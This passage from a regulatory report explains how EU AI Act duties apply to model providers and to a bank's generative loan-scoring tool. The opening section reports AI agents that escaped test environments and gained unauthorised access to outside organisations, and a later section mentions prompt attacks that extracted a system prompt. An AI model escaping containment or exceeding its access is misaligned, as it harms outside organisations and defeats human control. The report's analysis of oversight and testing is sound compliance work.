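The AI Office first used its powers over models after two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, after an agent escaped its testing environment. Anthropic then disclosed that a model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

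The AI Office sent its first information requests in August, though news reports give both August and October as dates for its requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. On the same day Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests.

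Euractiv linked the figure of more than 30 to questions about copyright, whose recipients included developers that had not published a summary of their training data. Some providers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen wanted to know how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies.

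Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October as companies the EU was investigating. Constantin (2026), recounting the Euronews story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests. The questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

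It is less clear when these two companies received their requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October. The topics Virkkunen listed in her October speeches closely match those of August, which suggests she was describing the same letters. But Stanciuc reports that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Those questions do not appear in the August accounts, so there may well have been a second round of requests.

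On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. Neither company therefore faced preliminary findings or a fine at that point.

### The dispute over the research exemption

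The Act exempts research before a release, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's powers. On their reading, the Act does not regulate what a developer does in its own laboratory, even if it goes badly wrong, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered would have to rely on other laws. Such an exemption has a reasonable purpose, because developers need to find out what a dangerous model can do, and the rules for products on the market are poorly suited to a prototype that may never be sold.

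The people who spoke to Bloomberg took the opposite view, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this, because its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers a model's development and would mean little there if everything before release were exempt. Loss of control is also one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess.

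A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to providers, and that a model that never reaches the market has no provider. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, but the Commission's case looks strongest if the model was on sale during the test or went on sale afterwards, and weakest if it was a purely internal prototype.

The Commission may not need to win this argument. It can set the test aside and ask how the company used what it learned. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face breach. The AI Office can ask how the Model Report for Astra took the breach into account, because the research exemption does not cover a model on the market. The August questions on security and monitoring also concern duties that apply to released models.

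### What a provider should have ready

According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model is a general-purpose or systemic-risk model, drafted its documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects the provider to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A provider that kept the figures can quickly produce a dated calculation of its training compute, but reconstructing one two years later is slow.

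The August questions are a good basis for a rehearsal, which lets a provider find any conflicting answers between its teams before the AI Office does. The provider can ask its staff to show, within two weeks, how its test environments contain agents, what access each outside evaluator had, what happened to each of their recommendations, and who monitors the model's use. For any incident, it should be able to produce the logs, the time staff first knew, and the changes it made to its risk assessment.

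The provider should also rehearse giving access to the model. It should set up an account with the same rights as its own safety engineers, remove the account's usage limits, and check that it can switch off logging for that account alone. A provider that has never tried this could easily miss the deadline in an access decision.

Documents that a provider submits to the Commission need a qualified electronic signature, a secure type of signature recognised by EU law. The Commission treats them as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, so submitting at the last minute is risky. A file that contains malware counts as not received, which could be a problem for a provider sending records of cyber tests in which the model wrote working attack code. The provider should agree in advance on a safe way to send such files.

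The Commission can ask a provider to justify its confidentiality claims for each document or part of a document and to supply a redacted copy. If the provider does not, the Commission may treat the contents as not confidential. Marking trade secrets when staff write a document takes much less work than searching thousands of pages for them under a deadline.

The provider should also choose outside lawyers and technical experts before it needs them, because its own employees cannot see the unredacted file and 21 days is little time to find people who understand the model. A case can run for ten years or more, so the provider should keep test records, incident logs and release decisions for at least that long after it withdraws a model.

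## Assessing a high-risk system built on a generative model

Once the high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027, the bank must carry out a conformity assessment of its loan-scoring tool. It collects the evidence, judges it and signs the result itself. The AI Office will not examine the tool, and no other authority has to do so before the bank starts using it.

### Internal control and notified bodies

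Article 43 of the Act sets out two routes for conformity assessment. The first is internal control, for which Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, mainly those in Articles 9 to 15. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match the documentation.

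Comparing the documentation with the actual development process is easy to skip, because the people doing it think they already know how they built the tool. An auditor can repeat the comparison by picking ten statements from the documentation, such as a claim that staff removed duplicate loan files, and checking each one against the development records.

On the second route, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Among the listed uses, this currently applies only to biometric systems, according to the Omnibus. Every biometrics provider will need a notified body unless the relevant standards or common specifications are ready by December 2027. Loan tools do not take this route, so a borrower who hears that one has passed its conformity assessment learns only that the bank itself judged it compliant.

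Notified bodies matter more for regulated products. Some product laws let manufacturers do without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards, and the Omnibus confirms that they keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI. But they must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements, so a lack of standards makes them more likely to need a notified body. To ease the shortage of notified bodies, those already approved under a product law may also assess the AI if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

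The Omnibus also sets codes for the technologies that notified bodies are competent to assess. One code covers generative systems, and another, for emerging technologies, covers "agentic AI". It is unclear which code applies to an agent built on a large language model, so its manufacturer should look for a body that holds both.

### What must exist before the bank uses the tool

The table gives the main requirements and examples of evidence for the loan tool.

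| Article | What the provider must do | Evidence for the loan tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including misuse, throughout the system's life | A dated list of risks, such as misread payslips or instructions hidden in an uploaded document, with a safeguard and a test for each |
| 10, data | Use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible, and examine it for bias | The origin of the loan files used for fine-tuning, known gaps, and results for different groups |
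| 11, technical documentation | Show how the system meets the requirements | The model version, prompt, settings, design decisions, test reports and monitoring plan |
| 12, logs | Make the system record events automatically | The model version, input, settings and score for each application |
| 13, instructions | Let users interpret the output and know its limits | A guide for loan officers with error rates and the kinds of applicant the bank did not test |
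| 14, human oversight | Let people understand the system, intervene and overrule it | Officers' authority to reject a score, and a trial showing that they notice bad ones |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | Results on past loans, on reworded or misspelled applications, and under attack |
| 17, quality management | Run documented procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring | Named owners, approval records for changes, and internal audits |

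Documenting human oversight is easier than showing that it works. To test it, the bank could give its officers 100 applications, 20 of them with deliberately wrong scores. If the officers overrule only three of the 20, the oversight is ineffective even though the button for rejecting a score works.

Testing for bias may require data that the bank does not normally use, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Omnibus allows a provider to process such sensitive data to detect bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The bank must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The bank may not give other parties access, which seems to rule out handing the data to an outside auditor. The auditor could still design the test and watch the bank run it.

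The bank also needs a written agreement with the maker of its licensed model. Under Article 25(4), this must specify the information, technical access and other help that the bank needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The exception for suppliers of free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a bank formally needs an agreement even with the maker of a model that anyone can download, though it would probably struggle to get one signed.

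### When an update triggers a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under the European Commission's text of Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The loan tool is not such a system, because it changes only when the bank retrains it, but planned retraining is not a substantial modification either.

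The bank should therefore write its update plan before the first assessment. For example, it might commit to retraining the same base model each January on the previous year's loan files and releasing the result only if it passes a fixed set of tests. A plan that only reserves the right to "update the model from time to time" is too vague to show what the bank assessed.

Moving to a new base model will probably require a new assessment, even if average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each misjudge 200 of 2,000 past applications, but have only 100 of those mistakes in common. The two versions then disagree about 200 applicants, a tenth of the total. The bank needs to identify them, since the new errors may fall mostly on one group. It must also repeat the attack tests and rewrite the officers' guide if the new model fails in different ways.

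Smaller changes are harder to classify. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. When its owner updates the document collection, the rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%. They say this is not a substantial modification because the model's weights have not changed. That seems too lenient, because the Act's definition depends on whether the provider planned the change and whether it affects compliance, and a system that gives twice as many false answers may no longer be accurate enough. But they are right that nobody may notice, because updating documents looks like routine maintenance.

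If the bank starts using its tool before December 2027, it does not need the first assessment until it significantly changes the tool's design. Switching to a new base model could be such a change, and the first time the bank has to assemble any of this evidence.

### Why the articles fit generative models badly

Articles 9 to 15 suit a conventional scoring model, which gives the same score whenever it receives the same application. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the loan tool might approve an applicant in 14 runs out of 20 and refuse them in the other six. A single accuracy figure would not show this inconsistency. The bank can reduce the randomness by changing the model's settings, but it has to record those settings, or nobody will be able to reconstruct a disputed decision.

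The training data are a second difficulty. The bank can examine its own loan files but not the 15 trillion tokens used to train the licensed model. On Paul and Nandy's reading, it does not have to. A company building on someone else's model only has to check that the model maker has published its training summary and document the data it controls itself. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, took a broader view and designed tests of the original training data for toxic language and for hostile wording around protected groups. They could not run these tests on any of their 12 models because they had no access to the data. Paul and Nandy's reading is the only one a bank could follow in practice, but it leaves the bank responsible for a bias whose source it cannot inspect, so the bank has to look for that bias in the tool's output.

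Many generative tasks are also open-ended. The bank can check a credit score against whether the borrower repaid, but there is no single correct paragraph explaining a refusal. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tools for explaining a language model's output, and found that a model's explanations of its own answers are often unreliable. If a loan officer reads "refused because of irregular income", that reason may sound plausible but have had nothing to do with the score.

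The bank can test the loan tool's score much as it would test an older model's if it restricts the output to a number from 0 to 100 and fixes the settings. It could leave out the written explanation, or have ordinary software produce it from recorded facts. Paul and Nandy therefore overstate the problem for this tool when they write that generative systems break four assumptions at once: a limited range of outputs, repeatable results, traceable data and decisions people can interpret.

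### From benchmarks to a verification framework

COMPL-AI was an early attempt to turn the Act into tests, by Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They derived technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals and matched these requirements to existing benchmarks. One benchmark checked whether a model's judgement of a person's income depended on the person's sex. Another used 74 questions, some misleading, to check whether a model would deny being human.

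"COMPL-AI Framework" tested nine open and three closed models on up to 23 benchmarks, scored each result from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 0.84 and Claude 3 Opus second with 0.82, while Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B tied for last with 0.72. The models differed far more in robustness and safety, where scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.83. None scored above 0.68 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

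Some scores reflected the tests more than the models. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them, and every model got zero for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark. Guldimann and colleagues used a simple average because the Act does not rank its requirements. However, the Act does not let a provider offset weak robustness with good privacy, so an overall score of 0.84 cannot mean "84% compliant". They also tested models in isolation and warned that COMPL-AI was not official auditing software. It could have helped the bank compare candidate models, but it did not assess loan officers, logs or fine-tuning data.

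Those models are long out of date, and later work has assessed more than the model. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 with 11 groups of requirements. It separates controls, which check that a procedure or safeguard exists, from tests, which measure what happens. Each method applies to one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the processes and the final product. For the loan tool, confirming that officers can override a score is a control, while comparing error rates across protected groups is a test.

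The framework would help the bank find missing evidence, but only about a fifth of its 66 methods are tests, so a provider could satisfy most of the list with good paperwork even if its model were poor. Buscemi and colleagues describe the framework as a reference to adapt, not a checklist.

The worked example is a system that detects cyberattacks inside cars, developed with a Swedish manufacturer. The system is not generative, and several entries describe what the company should do rather than what it has done. The fairness entry lists a balanced set of attack data, which is sensible for a car but would not show whether a loan tool treats people equally.

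### Governance-as-Code

Paul and Nandy turn the Act's requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks that address seven gaps between the Act and generative systems. The checks run in the automated pipeline that a software team uses to test and release changes, and some continue while the system is in use. Each result is saved with the number of the article it concerns.

| Gap | Article | What the software checks |
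|---|---|---|
| The same input can give different outputs | 10 | Whether records allow someone to reconstruct what the model received |
| Training data are hard to trace | 11 and 53 | Whether the model maker's summary exists and the company has documented its own data |
| Small updates change behaviour | 9 | Whether new documents, prompts or fine-tuning have led to a fresh review |
| The system acts faster than people can review | 14 | Whether irreversible actions wait for approval and people review enough of the rest |
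| "Appropriate" robustness has no number | 15 | Whether the system resists enough attacks to meet a declared threshold |
| New abilities appear unexpectedly | 9 | Whether monthly tests reveal abilities missing from the risk list |
| Bias can lie in tone and framing | 10 | Whether answers change with the user's apparent age, income, origin or gender |

For robustness, they calculate the lowest acceptable pass rate as follows:

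threshold = the higher of (minimum floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

Suppose the bank's documentation claims that the tool resists 95% of attacks, the bank tolerates a drop of three percentage points, and the floor is 90%. The threshold is then 92%, so a measured rate of 91% fails. If the bank had claimed only 88%, the threshold would be the 90% floor, and the same tool would pass. It is useful to tie the threshold to a provider's own claims, but a provider can lower it as far as the floor by claiming less, so the level of the floor is important. Paul and Nandy would take the floor from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. They accept that it currently rests on expert judgement, but an auditor can see the number and dispute it.

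To detect bias, the software sends the same request many times, changing only one detail about the user. It compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious they sound, how strongly they recommend something and how many figures they give. The check passes if no feature differs significantly between groups after correcting for the eight comparisons. A provider can make the check easier to pass by sending fewer requests, since small samples often miss real differences. An auditor should therefore ask how small a difference the test could have detected. For the loan tool, the bank should also compare the scores themselves, which matter more to an applicant than the tone.

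Paul and Nandy tried the method on two company systems. The first was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. Its rate of false answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks as staff rebuilt its document collection, and nobody reassessed the system. A third of the 42,000 examples used to fine-tune it had no recorded source. The company had never tested it for bias or against attacks. When Paul and Nandy ran both tests, three of the eight features varied with the user's apparent background, and 23% of attacks extracted the system prompt.

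The second system wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. Its filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of claims designed to mislead while being technically true. Its output also lacked the machine-readable marking that Article 50 requires.

The software reproduced all eight findings of a manual expert audit of the chatbot and all four for the marketing system. The chatbot audit took 72 hours manually and 18 hours with the software, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged.

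This is weaker evidence than the perfect match suggests. The manual audit was the only yardstick, so any problems that both methods missed would have gone undetected. Paul and Nandy do not say whether they finished writing the checks before they saw the auditors' findings. They report no false alarms, and they do not give hours for building the checks or for the marketing system. They acknowledge that two systems is a very small sample. The marketing system was not high-risk, so three of its four findings concern articles that did not apply to it.

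One of the chatbot findings depends on an unstated choice about what the sample should show. Staff reviewed 50 answers a day, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. Paul and Nandy do not give the number required. If the aim is a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers are enough, only nine more than staff reviewed. But if the aim is to estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, staff need to review about 370, more than seven times their daily sample.

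The bank could still use the method to catch changes between full assessments. The method can't replace the conformity assessment, because it leaves out the quality management system and takes the AI system's risk class as given. Paul and Nandy warn that a pass covers only the checks and thresholds someone has written into the software.

### Unfinished standards and the dispute over the rules

Harmonised standards could settle many of these choices. A standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems was published in October 2026, and the European Parliament's research service reported that the rest were still in development. The published standard can help the bank with Article 17, but it gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The bank still has to choose its own tests and pass marks for data, human oversight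 and accuracy, where generative models cause the most problems.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". A provider that lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack it when the 16-month delay ends (she counts 17 months). Standards meant for every sector may suit one and be nearly meaningless in another, and few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. She does not think simplifying the rules has to weaken protection. In her view, rules this complicated are applied inconsistently and favour companies with the most lawyers.

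In *The AI Omnibus*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to the delay for the opposite reason. It considers the delay deregulation because it postpones safeguards that had not yet started to apply. It wanted the Commission to keep the law as it was and provide guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli adds that the rules never legally depended on standards, since providers can show compliance in other ways. Enforcement does depend on national authorities, so she considers the member states' delays the more substantial factor.

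Caroli is right about the law, but without standards a cautious bank may overspend on tests, while a careless one may choose criteria that are too easy to meet. Raposo's point about notified bodies is serious for medical devices but hardly affects credit scoring, which doesn't use them. The delay also matters to someone refused a loan in 2027 by a tool that nobody had to assess.

Whether the requirements are excessive depends partly on what they cost, and the chatbot example gives a rough idea. Seventy-two hours of expert work is little for a company answering 12,000 queries a day, even if building the tests and fixing the faults took several times as much work. The audit found a rising error rate and a lack of attack and bias tests, which a careful company would want to know about even if no law required it. The cost would be a greater burden for a start-up. The Omnibus entitles smaller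 companies to a simplified documentation form, but the form won't specify what error rate is low enough.

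## What deploying organisations must do and record

The bank is a deployer of both its customer assistant and its loan tool. In December 2026, its duties as a deployer under the Act are fairly light. It must support its staff's understanding of AI, label some of what it publishes, and avoid the banned practices. The heavier duties, on oversight, logs, impact assessments and explanations, apply only to high-risk systems and start on 2 December 2027.

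Apart from the logs and the impact assessment, the Act mostly lets deployers decide how to record their compliance. A bank that complies without documenting it will have trouble proving that it did.

### Duties that already apply

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the amended text given by Osborne Clarke, organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Cobalt gives organising training as an example of a sufficient measure. The duty also covers outsiders who operate AI for the organisation, such as a contractor's staff who take over chats that the bank's assistant cannot handle.

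The best record is a register, usually held by the personnel department, of who uses which AI tool and what training they had for it. An auditor should take 20 names from the tool's access list and look for each in the register. Sampling from the attendance list would miss users who never attended training. The training must also take account of the people on whom the organisation uses the system, so a general video about chatbots is weak evidence that loan officers were suitably trained.

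Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer must disclose that an image, recording or video is a deepfake, meaning AI-made content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It must also disclose that text is AI-generated if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If the bank publishes a video of a synthetic copy of its chief executive announcing the annual results, the video needs a label. An AI-written article about what a rate rise means for mortgage holders may need one too, unless an editor has reviewed it and the bank takes editorial responsibility. The assistant's private answers to customers probably do not count as "published".

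The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an organisation as a deployer if it decides to use an AI system and how to use it, even if it has no technical control over the system. A bank that asks its advertising agency for a synthetic spokesperson is probably a deployer, but one that orders an advertisement and leaves the method to the agency is not. The bank's communications team should keep a copy of each AI-made item as it appeared, with either its label or the editor's name and the time of review. An auditor would pick items from the bank's website and ask how the bank made them. If an editor approved 2,000 words half a minute after the software produced them, it is doubtful that the exception for reviewed text applies.

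Deployers must also tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. This duty could apply to a bank that analyses callers' voices for signs of anger.

Article 50(1) requires the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are talking to a machine, although Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, puts this duty on deployers. The provider of the bank's assistant is its vendor. The bank takes over the duty if it modifies the assistant, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. Even if it is only a deployer, the bank should check that its web design has not hidden the vendor's notice.

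### A short file for the assistant

The assistant is not high-risk, so a few pages are enough. The head of customer service could keep them, with these contents:

- the assistant's purpose, vendor and current version, and the reasons why the bank considers it neither high-risk nor its own product
- a dated screenshot of the AI notice in the app, on the website and in any other channel
- the training register for staff who supervise the assistant or take over from it
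- the vendor's documents, the contract and the bank's own test results
- a list of changes, complaints and corrections

An auditor can check most of this in an afternoon by using the assistant as a customer would and comparing what it does with its stated purpose. If it tells people whether they can afford a loan, the purpose recorded in the file is wrong, and the bank may have a high-risk system without the required records.

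### Duties for high-risk systems

Article 26 sets most of the duties that apply from December 2027. The table also covers Articles 27 and 86 and shows what a fuller file for the loan tool could contain. The division of work is a suggestion, since the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

| Duty | Record | Who keeps it | What an auditor would sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the system as instructed, 26(1) | The instructions, matched step by step to the lending procedure | Head of lending | Loans of a type or size that the instructions exclude |
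| Competent human oversight, 26(2) | Officers' training and written authority; each overruled score, with reasons | Head of lending | Accepted and overruled scores from each officer |
| Relevant, representative input data, 26(4) | Data sources, quality checks, and a comparison with current applicants | Data team | Applications traced back to the original payslips |
| Monitoring, 26(5) | Monthly errors and complaints, and what the bank did about them | Model risk team | A month in which the figures got worse |
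| Incident reports, 26(5) | When staff noticed, whom they told, and whether they suspended the tool | Compliance | Complaints that never reached the incident register |
| Logs, 26(6) | Input, prompt, model version, settings and score | IT | Old decisions, rebuilt from the log alone |
| Notice to workers, 26(7) | The dated notice and proof of delivery | Personnel | The notice date against the tool's first use |
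| Notice to applicants, 26(11) | The wording used in each channel | Product team | Trial applications online, by phone and in a branch |
| Impact assessment, 27 | The completed template, its notification and all updates | Compliance | Its dates against the first live score and each model change |
| Explanations, 86 | Each request, the reply and the facts behind it | Complaints team | Refusal letters against the logs |

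Some of these documents will already exist, because the bank is also the tool's provider and must assess it before use. But a head-office test on past applications does not show how officers use the score in a busy branch.

If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a run of discriminatory refusals could be one even if nobody was hurt. Staff who think of incidents as outages will miss such cases. The bank is its own provider, so its first report goes to another department, but it must still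 notify the authority.

It is less clear whether the bank must notify workers about this tool. Article 26(7) covers workers who will be "subject to" a high-risk system at the workplace, but the loan tool scores applicants. The duty would clearly apply to a hiring tool or one that rates employees. Informing the loan officers anyway would take the bank very little effort.

Public authorities have an extra duty to register their use of most high-risk systems, and they may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

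The exemption for systems already in use before December 2027 covers "operators", which include deployers, so it seems to postpone Articles 26, 27 and 86, as well as the conformity assessment, until the system's design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, but the Act uses different words, and Cobalt warns that the Act does not explain how large the change must be. A bank that plans to rely on the exemption should keep dated proof of first use and a description of the system's design on that day.

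The Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidelines may settle some of these doubts.

### Where banking rules take over

Banks already have to follow EU financial services law on internal governance, so Article 26 of the AI Act lets them avoid duplicating some of that work. A bank that complies with those governance rules counts as having met the Act's monitoring duty. It keeps its AI system's logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

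Banking rules do not replace the bank's other duties on instructions, competent oversight, input data or notices to applicants. Whether they replace the duty to report incidents is uncertain, because that duty appears in the same subparagraph as monitoring, but the exception mentions only "the monitoring obligation". The bank would be mistaken to read the exception broadly, since an unnecessary report does little harm.

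An auditor should therefore ask the bank which governance procedure covers the loan tool and check whether the procedure mentions the tool. A general model-risk policy is not evidence of monitoring if nobody has applied it to the tool.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, applies to fewer organisations than Article 26. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the listed high-risk uses. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to assess creditworthiness must therefore make the assessment, but a private company that uses a hiring tool and provides no public services does not have to. The consumer organisation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article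 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises this limited scope and the lack of procedural safeguards.

The bank must complete the assessment before it first uses the tool and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Suppose it starts in January 2028. An outline that follows the six parts of Article 27(1) might read:

1. Process: the tool scores consumer loan applications from 0 to 100, and an officer sees the score and makes the decision.
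2. Period and frequency: two years from January 2028, with about 20,000 applications a year.
3. People affected: applicants, joint borrowers and guarantors, and in particular people with irregular income, short credit histories or documents in another language.
4. Risks of harm: the tool may wrongly refuse 6% of creditworthy applicants with irregular income, compared with 2% of others. It may also infer an illness from payments on a bank statement.
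5. Human oversight: an officer reviews every proposed refusal, can overrule it without a manager's consent, and has time set aside to do so.
6. If harm occurs: the head of lending suspends the tool, officers decide affected cases again without it, and applicants can complain to a team outside the lending department.

The fourth part takes the most work. If 3,000 creditworthy applicants have irregular income and 17,000 do not, error rates of 6% and 2% mean 180 wrong refusals in the smaller group and 340 in the larger one. The overall rate is 2.6%, so reporting only that figure would hide the much higher rate among applicants with irregular income.

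A single score for all rights would hide problems in the same way. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers on method but does not have the force of official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without using numbers or averaging across rights. The bank would therefore have to deal with a high risk of discrimination even if the risk to privacy was low.

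FRA (2025), the EU's fundamental rights agency, found from interviews that many developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI do not know how to assess its risks to fundamental rights systematically. The Catalan data protection authority offers a free desktop tool for this (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, also free, combines the fundamental rights assessment with the one that data protection law requires. It runs to 64 pages and has a heading for the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses. Article 27 does not require a deployer to consult anyone, but a few interviews with refused applicants might well reveal harms that a compliance team would not think of.

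The official form is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and says deployers will have to use the final version. The bank can start gathering the facts now, since the draft follows the same six parts. The Omnibus also lets it refer to or copy the overlapping parts of its data protection assessment. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one made by the provider, but a mortgage assessment would need substantial changes to fit small consumer loans.

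### Explaining a decision

Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan will often qualify. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but need not describe how the model works internally. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

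A useful reply might say that the tool scored the application 38, that the bank normally refuses applications scoring below 45, and that an officer confirmed the refusal after checking that existing debt payments took up half the applicant's income. The bank should base the reply on the log and the officer's notes, not on the language model's explanation of its score, which is unreliable.

An auditor can test the procedure by picking ten refusals, including some where nobody asked for an explanation, and checking whether staff can write an explanation for each from the records. If they can't, the bank won't be able to provide one when somebody asks.

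### What to ask of suppliers

Under Article 13, a deployer of a high-risk system is entitled to instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. If the bank licensed its loan tool to a smaller lender, the lender could insist on these instructions but would have no general right to the full technical documentation, which the bank prepares for the authorities.

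The bank has no similar right for its assistant, and the vendor does not have to pass on the model maker's documentation. Whatever else the bank wants has to be in the contract. It should ask for:

- notice before any change to the model, the system prompt or the filters, with time to test the new version
- logs that include prompts and any documents the assistant looked up, in a form the bank can export
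- test results with the date, model version, languages and number of questions
- prompt warning of serious faults found by other customers
- permission to run its own tests and show the results to an auditor

A small customer may get only some of this. It should keep any refusals on file as a record of the gaps it knew about when it decided to go ahead.

Supplier documents rarely cover the deployer's own circumstances. Suppose the vendor reports that 3% of the assistant's answers are wrong, but the bank tries 200 real customer questions and finds 14 wrong answers, or 7%. If the vendor's rate held for the bank's questions, a result this bad would occur by chance in fewer than 0.5% of tests. The cause could be an outdated fee list among the bank's own documents, which no test by the vendor would have found.

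The smaller lender would have to check whether its applicants resemble those in the bank's tests of the loan tool, because a tool tested mainly on salaried city workers may do badly with farmers whose income arrives twice a year. The lender must also test the tool with its own cut-off score, its own officers and any language the bank did not try. Checking whether a system behaves as the organisation publicly promises requires separate tests.

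### Common failures in the records

The first thing to look for is human oversight that never changes a result. Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, warn about medical decisions in which human control is formally present but superficial, and loan officers with a queue of applications face the same temptation. Suppose the tool misjudges 10% of applications and officers notice one in five of these errors. They should then overrule about 2% of scores, or ten in 500. The chance of seeing no overruled scores at all would be:

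(1 − 0.02)^500 ≈ 0.00004

Under the bank's assumptions, the chance of seeing no overruled scores in 500 is about 1 in 24,000. A bank that sees none should suspect that its officers notice far fewer errors than it assumed, or that the tool makes far fewer. It can find out which by planting some wrong scores, as in the oversight trial before release. A high overrule rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, because officers may overrule the tool mainly in favour of applicants who resemble themselves.

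Logs often lack the prompts. A typical record shows the time, the officer and the score, which is enough for an older scoring model with fixed rules. A language model's score also depends on the instructions, the model version and the text extracted from the applicant's documents. If somebody changed the prompt in March, nobody can explain a refusal from February without the old wording. The storage required is too small to justify leaving this information out. A record of 10,000 tokens takes roughly 40 kilobytes as plain text, so 20,000 applications a year need about 800 megabytes, not counting scanned documents. Privacy is a stronger concern, so the bank should restrict who can read the records.

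Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, subject to other laws. If the bank deleted its logs after six months, they would be gone when an applicant refused in January complained in September. If the vendor holds the logs, the bank may not control them unless the contract gives it control.

The impact assessment also goes out of date, usually after a model change. Article 27 requires an update when the deployer considers that one of the six parts has changed. Although the model itself is not one of the six, replacing it can change one that is, the risks of harm, by changing whom the tool wrongly refuses. This can happen even if the bank's process, applicants and officers stay the same. The simplest remedy is to require a signed decision on the assessment with every release, even if the decision is that nothing needs to change. An auditor can then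 check that each model version in the logs has a matching decision.

### Fines

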